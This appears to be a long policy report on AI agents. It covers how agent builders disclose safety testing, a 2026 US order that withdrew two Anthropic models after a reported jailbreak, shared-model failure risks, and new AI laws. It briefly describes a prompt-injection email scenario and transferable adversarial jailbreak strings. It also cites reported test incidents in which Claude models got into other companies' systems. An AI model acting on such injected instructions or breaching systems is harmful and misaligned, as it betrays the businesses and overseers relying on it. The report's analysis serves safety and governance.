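The published totals by product type are enough to set limits on how many entries each kind of builder leaves blank. The 13 enterprise agents are missing 69 entries. Five of these agents come from labs or startups, and since no agent except Manus and Kimi is missing more than six entries, those five account for at most 30 of the blanks. The other eight, all from established software firms, must be missing at least 39. By the same reasoning, the three browser agents from established firms are missing at least 12. Together, these 11 agents from established firms are missing at least 51 of 88 entries, or 58%.

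The labs' ten agents can't be missing that many, because their total is at most 43 of 80 entries, or 54%. Chat agents are missing 42 entries in all. Manus and Kimi account for 14 of these, and the startups' other three chat agents must each be missing at least one, since only Claude Code is missing none. That leaves at most 25 for the labs' seven chat agents. The labs' other three products are missing at most six each, for 18 more at most.

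| | Frontier labs | Established software firms | Startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the sample | 10, from 3 companies | 11, from 11 companies | 9, from 8 companies |
| Safety entries with no information | 14 to 43 of 80 (18–54%) | 51 to 66 of 88 (58–75%) | 27 to 56 of 72 (38–78%) |
| Agent-specific system cards, by the looser count | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents named as having third-party tests | 3 | 0 | 0 |
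| Agents with known incidents or reported concerns | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Labs as a group therefore disclose more about safety than established software firms. Startups vary too much to rank as a group. Seven of the thirty agents have open-source scaffolding, but companies run all of them, so the sample includes no independent project like OpenClaw to compare with the rest.

A new policy at one of the three labs could change the result considerably. Microsoft also makes the comparison less clear, because it counts here as an established software firm, but Staufer and colleagues rank its safety reporting with the labs' as the most consistent and extensive.

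Some of the difference between builders may come from the kinds of products they make. Seven of the labs' ten agents are chat agents, while established firms have none. When a lab sells a platform for businesses to build their own agents, its disclosure looks more like a software firm's. OpenAI's AgentKit, like the platforms from Zapier and Salesforce, comes with optional guardrails and little information about any built-in protection.

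Roughly a quarter of the agents in each group have known incidents, a much more even spread than for test results. Outside researchers can find a flaw in any company's product, even if the company publishes nothing. But they probably spend more time on famous products, so these counts are a poor guide to which agents are safest.

### System cards and security certificates

Seven of the labs' ten agents have system cards that cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT Agent would break usage policies, give in to attempts to bypass its safeguards, state falsehoods or treat groups of people unfairly. OpenAI also tested whether it would help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

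Software firms more often cite security certificates and audits. For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines a company's controls over customer data, such as whether former employees lose their access. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and FedRAMP High lets US government agencies put some of their most sensitive unclassified data on a cloud service. Agentforce has all three, although six of its safety fields are blank.

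A chart in the *2025 AI Agent Index* conference paper shows that 20 of the 21 American agents and all four agents from Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands document at least one such standard, but only one of the five Chinese agents does.

Suppose a stranger emails a business, and hidden text in the message tells the business's sales agent to forward the customer list. A SOC 2 auditor could find every password rule in order without testing the agent with such an email. A lab's test for help with biological weapons would also miss the problem. Finding it would require attacking the whole agent while it was connected to a mailbox and customer records. Other risks fall outside what system cards normally cover, which is model behaviour. Thieves used stolen access tokens to take data through Drift, and a business worried about that should ask how its supplier stores tokens.

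A newer standard, ISO 42001, comes closer to joining the two because it covers how a company manages its AI systems. But it certifies a company's procedures, so an agent from a certified company could still fall for the email.

The labs usually have both compliance certificates and published test results. Anthropic's certificates for Claude Code include SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and FedRAMP High. A bank comparing Claude Code with Agentforce would therefore find similar assurances about its data, but published test results only for Claude Code.

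HubSpot, a software firm, describes how it addresses its agents' risks but doesn't publish evidence that its measures work. Its *Breeze Agents* page lists a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and two checklists from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. One checklist covers the ten main risks of language models and ranks prompt injection first. Breeze also uses PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta. A company called PacketLabs has tried to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no methods or results from that test. Customers therefore can't tell how often a prompt injection attack succeeds, even though they can see that HubSpot has considered the risk.

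Salesforce's research division built CRMArena, a test that simulates realistic customer-service and sales work, and Salesforce presents it as a way to make agents safer and more reliable. But at the end of 2025, the Index still listed no benchmark results for Agentforce.

Many companies also publish a safety framework, which sets out how they intend to manage risk. Staufer and colleagues found references to a framework for 15 of the 30 agents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and no documented framework for 10. Among the five Chinese agents, only Z.ai's had one, although the conference paper's chart seems to show two. The frameworks vary a lot. Salesforce's consists of principles and guidelines for responsible AI, while Anthropic's commits the company to particular tests. In either case, a buyer still needs results to know whether the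 company did what it said it would.

### Other surveys leave out most agent builders

The best-known surveys of AI companies' openness and safety focus on model developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest. Any real decline was smaller than the drop in the average, because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time.

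Only six of the survey's 13 companies also have an agent among the thirty: Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Writer. The survey does not cover Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow, HubSpot or Perplexity. It also scores models rather than agents, and a company can be open about its model but document its agent less well. IBM ranked first with its Granite 3.3 model, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent in four products, including IBM's agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate.

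Companies also differ in how much they help researchers assess their transparency. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers had to prepare Anthropic's report themselves, although Anthropic makes the only agent with a full set of safety entries.

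The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies, none higher than a C+. All eight develop foundation models, and five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Z.ai) built at least one of the thirty agents. Together, the two surveys leave out 15 of the 22 companies that built the thirty agents.

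The labs' newer system cards have not closed this gap. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, includes tests of prompt injection in coding and web browsing. A startup that builds an agent on the model can learn something from those results, but its agent has different tools and permissions and may fail where Anthropic's did not.

### Why safety practice is uneven

Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies publish and did not test why, so any explanation has to come from the pattern itself.

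Cost probably helps explain why small builders disclose little about safety. To test a whole agent, a company has to connect it to realistic tools, write attacks, run them many times and check what happened, then repeat much of this when the model changes. A lab can spread the expense over every product that runs on the model. But Salesforce and SAP could easily afford such tests, so cost doesn't explain why the large software firms publish so little.

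Customer demand better explains what those firms disclose. A bank's purchasing department will often ask for a SOC 2 report before it signs a contract, but is less likely to have a standard question about prompt injection. The labs have the same certificates where they sell to businesses, which also suggests that buyers get the documents they insist on. If so, a few large customers, such as governments, could quickly change what builders disclose by asking for test results on the agent they are buying.

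Some builders may leave safety testing to their model suppliers. ServiceNow, for example, refers its customers to the original developers' model cards. But this can't fully explain the missing disclosures, because Moonshot trains its own models and its entry is still tied for the emptiest with that of Manus, which began by using other companies' models.

Platform companies can also reply that there is no single agent to test, since each customer adds its own instructions and triggers. That is a fair reason not to guarantee how every customer's agent will behave, but the companies could still publish test results for the agents they supply. HubSpot, for example, could attack each of its ready-made agents using invented customer records and report how often the attacks worked.

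Public commitments better explain what the labs choose to report. Anthropic and OpenAI commit in their frameworks to testing their models for catastrophic risks, and much of their system cards describes those tests. Both companies have also warned publicly that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, so they would look careless if they released a new model without saying how they had tested it. A company that sells software for tracking sales leads isn't expected to explain its testing in this way.

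Legal requirements can't explain much of the pattern of disclosure at the end of 2025. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, before governments had passed any of the main laws on frontier models. California's law for frontier developers took effect on 1 January 2026, a day after the Index's cutoff date, although some companies may have prepared for it early.

Customer demand and public commitments together seem the most convincing explanation, because they account for differences in what companies disclose as well as how much. But with only 22 companies, it is impossible to separate the effects of these two factors from those of company size or product type.

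### Whether silence means that nobody tested

A blank in the Index means that the researchers found no public information. The company may have tested thoroughly without publishing the results. HubSpot, for example, had a penetration test but published no results, and other companies may share theirs with customers under confidentiality agreements. Staufer and colleagues caution that developers of the Chinese agents may likewise follow standards without documenting it publicly. They also read documents only in English and Mandarin, which may put a German company like SAP at a slight disadvantage.

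When the researchers asked companies for corrections, they explained what "None found" meant, so a company could have replied with a link to a public page. Few replied in any detail, so some of the others may have had no such page. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies ignore emails from academics for many reasons.

A company might also withhold safety information so that attackers can't study its defences. That is a good reason to withhold the wording of an attack that works, but a much weaker one for withholding how often attacks succeed, which tells an attacker little and helps a customer decide what the agent may safely do. An unpublished test may still make a product safer, but a business choosing between two agents can't use it, and neither can a regulator checking the company's claims.

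Disclosure doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Claude Code had the fullest entry in the Index, yet attackers used it in a cyber-espionage campaign, which Anthropic made public in November 2025. Agentforce's entry is blank for known incidents, which may mean that there were none or that nobody has looked hard enough. A buyer who counted reported problems would prefer Agentforce to Claude Code, and almost any agent to OpenClaw. If enough buyers or regulators did this, companies would have a strong reason to report less.

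Nobody can yet check whether the agents with the fullest safety entries also do the least damage, because that would take reliable figures on harm. Smith (2026), in *report on foundation model impacts released*, describes a study of 13 model providers, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, that followed earlier work by the non-profit Partnership on AI. The study found better information than ever on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but no reliable picture of how common harms and serious incidents are.

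## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models and the risk of shared dependence

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within five hours of receiving the order. It restored them on 1 July. Few businesses relied on a model that was three days old, and Anthropic's older models kept working. But nearly all the leading agents from outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and a future withdrawal could remove a model that thousands of products need. The same dependence also gives governments a quick way to stop a dangerous model.

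### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that look for software flaws to fix.

Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and resells its models, told officials on Thursday evening that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies had called the administration by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic left them running.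 The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

The order was an export control, although the models stayed on their usual servers. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national in the US as an export to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered a German engineer in California as well as a customer in Berlin. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

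The shutdown was abrupt. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, but an agent with no instructions for handling the error would have stopped working.

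On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for six times as long as it was on the market before the withdrawal.

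### Who switched models and who lost service

GitHub had added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding agent on launch day. It suspended the model throughout Copilot on 12 June but kept the other Claude models available (GitHub, 2026). Many business customers would not have noticed, because Fable 5 was off until an administrator enabled it. Amazon's cloud service revoked access to both models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Buying Claude through a different seller therefore did not protect customers from the withdrawal.

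Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, says it avoided any interruption by automatically moving every agent that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 (Spiro, 2026). *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, the source of this claim, is company marketing and includes no measurements of how well the agents worked on the older model. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after 1 July unless customers switched them back. Cosmic chooses replacements from the same provider, which works if one model becomes unavailable but not if all of the provider's models do.

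Switching models can also change what happens to a customer's data. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for misuse, but retains no data from the other Claude models in Copilot. The move to Opus 4.8 in June was therefore unlikely to cause a privacy problem, but an automatic switch to Fable 5 could break a promise a business had made to its clients.

Cursor users could work with other models but had to wait for Fable 5. In the forum thread *Will Fable 5 be returning in Cursor?*, some kept asking for it after Anthropic announced its return, until Cursor's staff confirmed it was back.

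Organisations that used Mythos 5 for security work found it harder to replace. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, lost access, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. Companies lost some of the time they had hoped to spend repairing their systems before attackers got similar tools. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to reverse the ban.

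The British government's AI testing institute also lost access, according to techplay.gg's *Anthropic AI Model Mythos breached classified US systems within hours*. If so, the order denied the model to one of the few public bodies equipped to judge how dangerous it was.

### A weak test, and a longer-established model that failed

A business that loses a three-day-old model can usually go back to the one it used the week before. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most large companies had not yet meaningfully built Fable 5 into their products, and says the withdrawal probably did them little harm. The smooth switch to Opus 4.8 is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if Anthropic had to withdraw all its models.

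An outage at OpenAI a year earlier affected a much more established service. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API produced errors for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the fault to a routine operating-system update that disconnected many of its servers from the network. At worst, about a third of ChatGPT requests and a quarter of API requests failed. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT by then, and many businesses had built products on the same models.

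Fable 5 was completely unavailable for 19 days, but few customers relied on it and it had a close substitute. OpenAI's models failed intermittently for less than a day, but far more people were relying on them. There is no public count of the agents that stopped in either event, and neither event was nearly as severe as losing a whole model family for weeks.

Customers who plan to switch providers in an emergency also need the second provider to have enough spare capacity. Suppose three providers carry 50%, 30% and 20% of all requests and the largest one fails. The other two would have to double their combined traffic to serve everyone. In June 2024, Claude and Perplexity had trouble on the same morning as ChatGPT. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users had overwhelmed the other two services, though nobody confirmed it.

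Rival models can share other suppliers too. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for millions of sites, kept many people from reaching either ChatGPT or Claude. A customer who had prepared to switch from one to the other could still have lost access to both. Engineers call a component like this a single point of failure because its failure stops everything that depends on it.

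Forrester recommends listing every task that depends on one particular model and testing a replacement in advance. It also advises businesses to ask their software suppliers for the same information, which customers of a product like HubSpot's Breeze may not have. Forrester argues that buying a non-American model would only make a business dependent on another government. European executives may find this argument less reassuring than American ones do. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, as saying that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously until that weekend.

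### Thirty agents on one model

Sharing a model changes how agents' failures are spread over the year, but it need not make the average agent less reliable. Suppose thirty businesses each use an agent, and each agent fails on 1% of days. The expected number of failures is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 a day, or about 110 a year, whether the agents run on thirty models or one.

| | Thirty independent models | Three independent models, ten agents on each | One shared model |
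|---|---|---|---|
| Expected agent failures per day | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Days per year with any failure | About 95 | About 11 | About 4 |
| Chance that all thirty fail on a given day | 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

If thirty agents run on independent models, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of a day without any failure is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Something therefore breaks on about one day in four, usually a single agent. If all thirty share one model with the same failure rate, they fail on about four days a year, all at the same time.

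For a business that cares only about its own agent, the three columns are equally bad. The difference between them matters when customers would otherwise turn to a competitor. A traveller can use another airline if one airline's booking agent fails, but if every airline's agent fails on the same afternoon, the phone lines will probably fail too. Harm often grows faster than the number of agents that fail at once, and when it does, the shared model is worse even though the average number of failures is the same.

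But the example leaves out some advantages of a shared model. A large provider can afford better engineers and spare servers, which might reduce the failure rate from 1% of days to 0.5%. It can also repair a fault once for all its customers, whereas thirty small providers would each have to make the repair, and some might not notice the fault for weeks.

### Shared mistakes

A model that works normally but makes the same mistake in every product can do harm for much longer than an outage, because an outage is obvious. Researchers call widespread reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

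Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared system doesn't fail. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own recruiter, who makes some errors, or a slightly more accurate algorithm that both firms can use. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same ranking. If they use separate recruiters, the second firm's recruiter assesses the remaining applicants independently.

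Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the two firms can make worse hires on average when both use the better algorithm. Yet each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to go back to its recruiter. The result applies to agents that compete for the same limited things, such as job candidates, and is less relevant to thirty agents that answer emails for thirty companies.

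Shared dependence may also concentrate mistakes on the same people. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject about one good applicant in a thousand, but if their mistakes are identical, all three will reject one in ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether shared components produce this pattern. It found that the same people reliably lost out more often when systems shared training data. The results for shared foundation models were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task. Two agents that run on Claude may therefore make different mistakes if their builders give them different instructions and tools.

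Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different developers, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text.

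This matters for businesses that use one model to check another. If three models each miss 10% of bad invoices and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8%. If they all miss the same invoices, the vote still misses 10%, even though the business has paid for three models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models asked to grade others tend to favour those that resemble themselves. Both papers tested models answering questions or judging text, so they don't show how often whole agents fail together. Tools and approval steps might catch some shared errors before they do damage.

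### Shared security weaknesses

An attacker has much more reason to study a model that runs thirty agents than a model that runs one. A prompt injection that works on the model may work on many products built on it, unless a builder's own safeguards stop it. Some attacks also carry over between different developers' models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found strings of text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tested the same strings on closed models. The attack worked on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 and about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are now old, but the gap suggests that using a mixture of providers can offer some protection even when an attack spreads.

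While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Every product that uses Fable 5 received this protection at once, without its builder having to install anything. The main drawback, which also affects all of these products, is that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a coding agent may now switch to a weaker model partway through a job.

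### Fewer models to inspect

If many agents depend on a few models, a small number of evaluators can test the models behind all of them. Anthropic says that before the launch, it, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. If such a test took 3,000 hours, testing three models would take five people about a year. Testing thirty in the same time would take fifty people, and there may not be enough qualified testers to hire. Evaluators would still have to test each agent with its own tools, but they could build on the results for its underlying model.

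Concentration also makes a decision easy to enforce. The government sent one letter to one company, and by the end of the evening the models were gone from Copilot, Amazon's cloud and every other authorised product around the world. The government did not have to find the deployers or persuade a foreign regulator to help. If Fable 5 had been helping criminals break into hospitals, withdrawing it within hours would have been far better than sending separate orders to hundreds of agent builders over months. But such an order couldn't delete an open-weight model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

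This advantage disappears when a similar capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic reports that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, also showed how to exploit the single flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit. If those tests are right, the order removed the newest of several models that could do the work and left the others running. A similar letter to Kimi's Chinese developer would have had little effect.

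The order concerned foreign nationals, but in practice Americans lost access too. Forrester notes that a provider able to verify nationality might have kept serving its American customers, provided that those customers could control which of their staff used the model. Verification would make a future order more precise, but it would require collecting citizenship details from millions of people, many of whom may prefer an occasional outage to sharing that information.

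### What Anthropic and the government disputed

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to what the researchers had found. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that if one narrow example were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

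Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused or fixed the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia could obtain the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks as Fable 5 ban spirals* reports that officials reportedly suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass.

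Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak. It named the models that could do the same things, so others can repeat its tests, and it says that Commerce Department researchers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic ran the comparison, chose whom to show the report, and had a great deal of revenue at stake. If the government had secret evidence about Chinese access, the public record would look much the same, and outsiders would have no way to judge that evidence.

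Both sides also had interests that make their accounts harder to trust. The administration had been in a long dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Lawfare notes that the Defense Secretary celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the end of June the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not its only target. Amazon, whose report set off the crisis, also sells its own models.

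### Checks on the power to withdraw a model

The government exercised this power with very little review. The kind of letter it used takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control office, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Export Control Reform Act exempts most such decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court.

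The legal basis was uncertain too. Tech Policy Press points out that export controls assume something moves from one country to another, but the models' weights never left the United States. Harvard Law Review adds that a model clearly releases each answer to the user who receives it, but the order covered the models themselves, and the Commerce Department's export control office has said that potential access does not count as a release. A court might have settled these questions, but Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

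The Commerce Department reserved the right, in the letter that ended the controls, to bring them back if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria or procedure for doing so. Anthropic's commitments include early access for government testers, which is useful for safety, and a supply of computing power for government research. A company that could suddenly lose its best product is in a weak position to refuse further requests, including some unrelated to safety.

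Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process based on technical facts. That process would include an agreed way to measure danger. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first point. The scale would be more convincing if independent testers did the scoring, since a developer has a reason to score its own models' flaws low.

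American aviation law suggests a way to act quickly and still have the decision reviewed. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately. The airline then has two days to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency was real, and the board has five days to decide. Under a similar rule for AI models, the government could have shut down Fable 5 on 12 June but would have had to show its evidence to an independent panel, in secret if necessary, by about 19 June. The panel would need technical staff and access to the model, so any shutdown order should exempt official testers.

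Deployers need a different kind of protection, because they lose service whether or not the order was justified. When the danger is not immediate, a government could give them a few days to test a replacement before they lose access to the model. It could also require providers to keep an older model available, as Anthropic did in June, with an error message that directed users to it.

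## Which agent builders the new AI laws and commitments cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover companies that train very large models, but most agent builders use other companies' models. OpenAI, which trains its own, almost certainly has duties under both laws, while HubSpot, Salesforce and Perplexity appear to have none. The EU's AI Act applies to all four, but its strictest rules for particular uses of AI do not start until December 2027. The White House Accord is voluntary and covers only the six companies that signed it. An agent builder outside these rules may still have to pay for harm under laws on negligence and defective products.

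### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computing used in later fine-tuning toward the total, so a developer can't avoid the computing threshold by training a model in stages.

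Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as intended uses, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. California officials, but not the public, may therefore learn about some of the internal agents that the AI Agent Index left out.

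Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. A lab with $400 million in revenue and a large enough model would have to report an incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A runaway agent would fit that description, but almost every agent failure so far has caused far too little harm to qualify.

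New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match most of this, including the thresholds, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost a large developer $3 million. Large developers must also file a statement with the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners, and file again if ownership of a frontier model changes. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

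The New York law gives people harmed by an agent no right to sue. The bill, published by the New York State Senate, also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. An agent builder with no duties under the law could therefore still take the blame in a lawsuit over a model it rents.

### The EU's separate rules for models and systems

The AI Act has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, both the model and the system around it are regulated, and their providers can have different duties. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the same view but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

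The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that a model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ operations. Its provider must document the model, summarise the training data and give builders the information they need to use it properly. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have the heavier duties in Europe, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

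A builder that modifies someone else's model can become a model provider. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reports that this happens when the builder changes the model significantly, as indicated by using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If a lab trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a startup would pass this threshold by using more than 10²⁴ to modify it. The startup's duties would then usually cover only the modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Writing instructions, connecting a mailbox or turning off approvals requires no training, so a builder can greatly change what an agent does without coming near the threshold.

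The rules for systems depend on what the provider intends the agent to do. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A customer service agent only has to meet transparency rules, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. Under draft Commission guidelines, summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, a complex agentic system would be assessed as a whole, which should make it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment agent into several harmless-looking parts.

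Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The transparency rules were not delayed. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A European shopper who writes to a business that uses a Breeze agent should therefore now know that an AI is replying. AAIF, the foundation that now looks after the Model Context Protocol, warns builders that the Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

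The same amendment lets the EU's AI Office supervise certain systems whose providers also supply the underlying model. One regulator could then examine both ChatGPT Agent and the GPT model it runs on, which is a practical advantage of having one company build the whole product. If an agent runs on another company's model, responsibility may be split between the AI Office and a national authority.

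### What the White House Accord adds

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The controls should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Three of the six companies had disclosed such incidents, including four in which Claude models got into other companies' systems during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

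This promise is more relevant to agents than most of SB 53, since a model needs tools before it can break into anything. But it covers the signatories' own models, which leaves out some large agent builders. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing.

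Nobody can enforce the accord's commitment in court, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out. The article objects that the signatories only "believe" they "should" adopt the controls, words that a government lawyer would strike from an enforceable agreement. That objection is slightly unfair, because the accord's closing lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), say the companies "are committed to doing this".

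The companies have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor, but they may find it harder to judge the audit, because the auditors report to the board committee and the accord sets no common test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

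### The tests applied to seven builders

The table uses public facts, but several answers depend on training figures that companies don't publish. The EU column assumes each company offers its agent in Europe.

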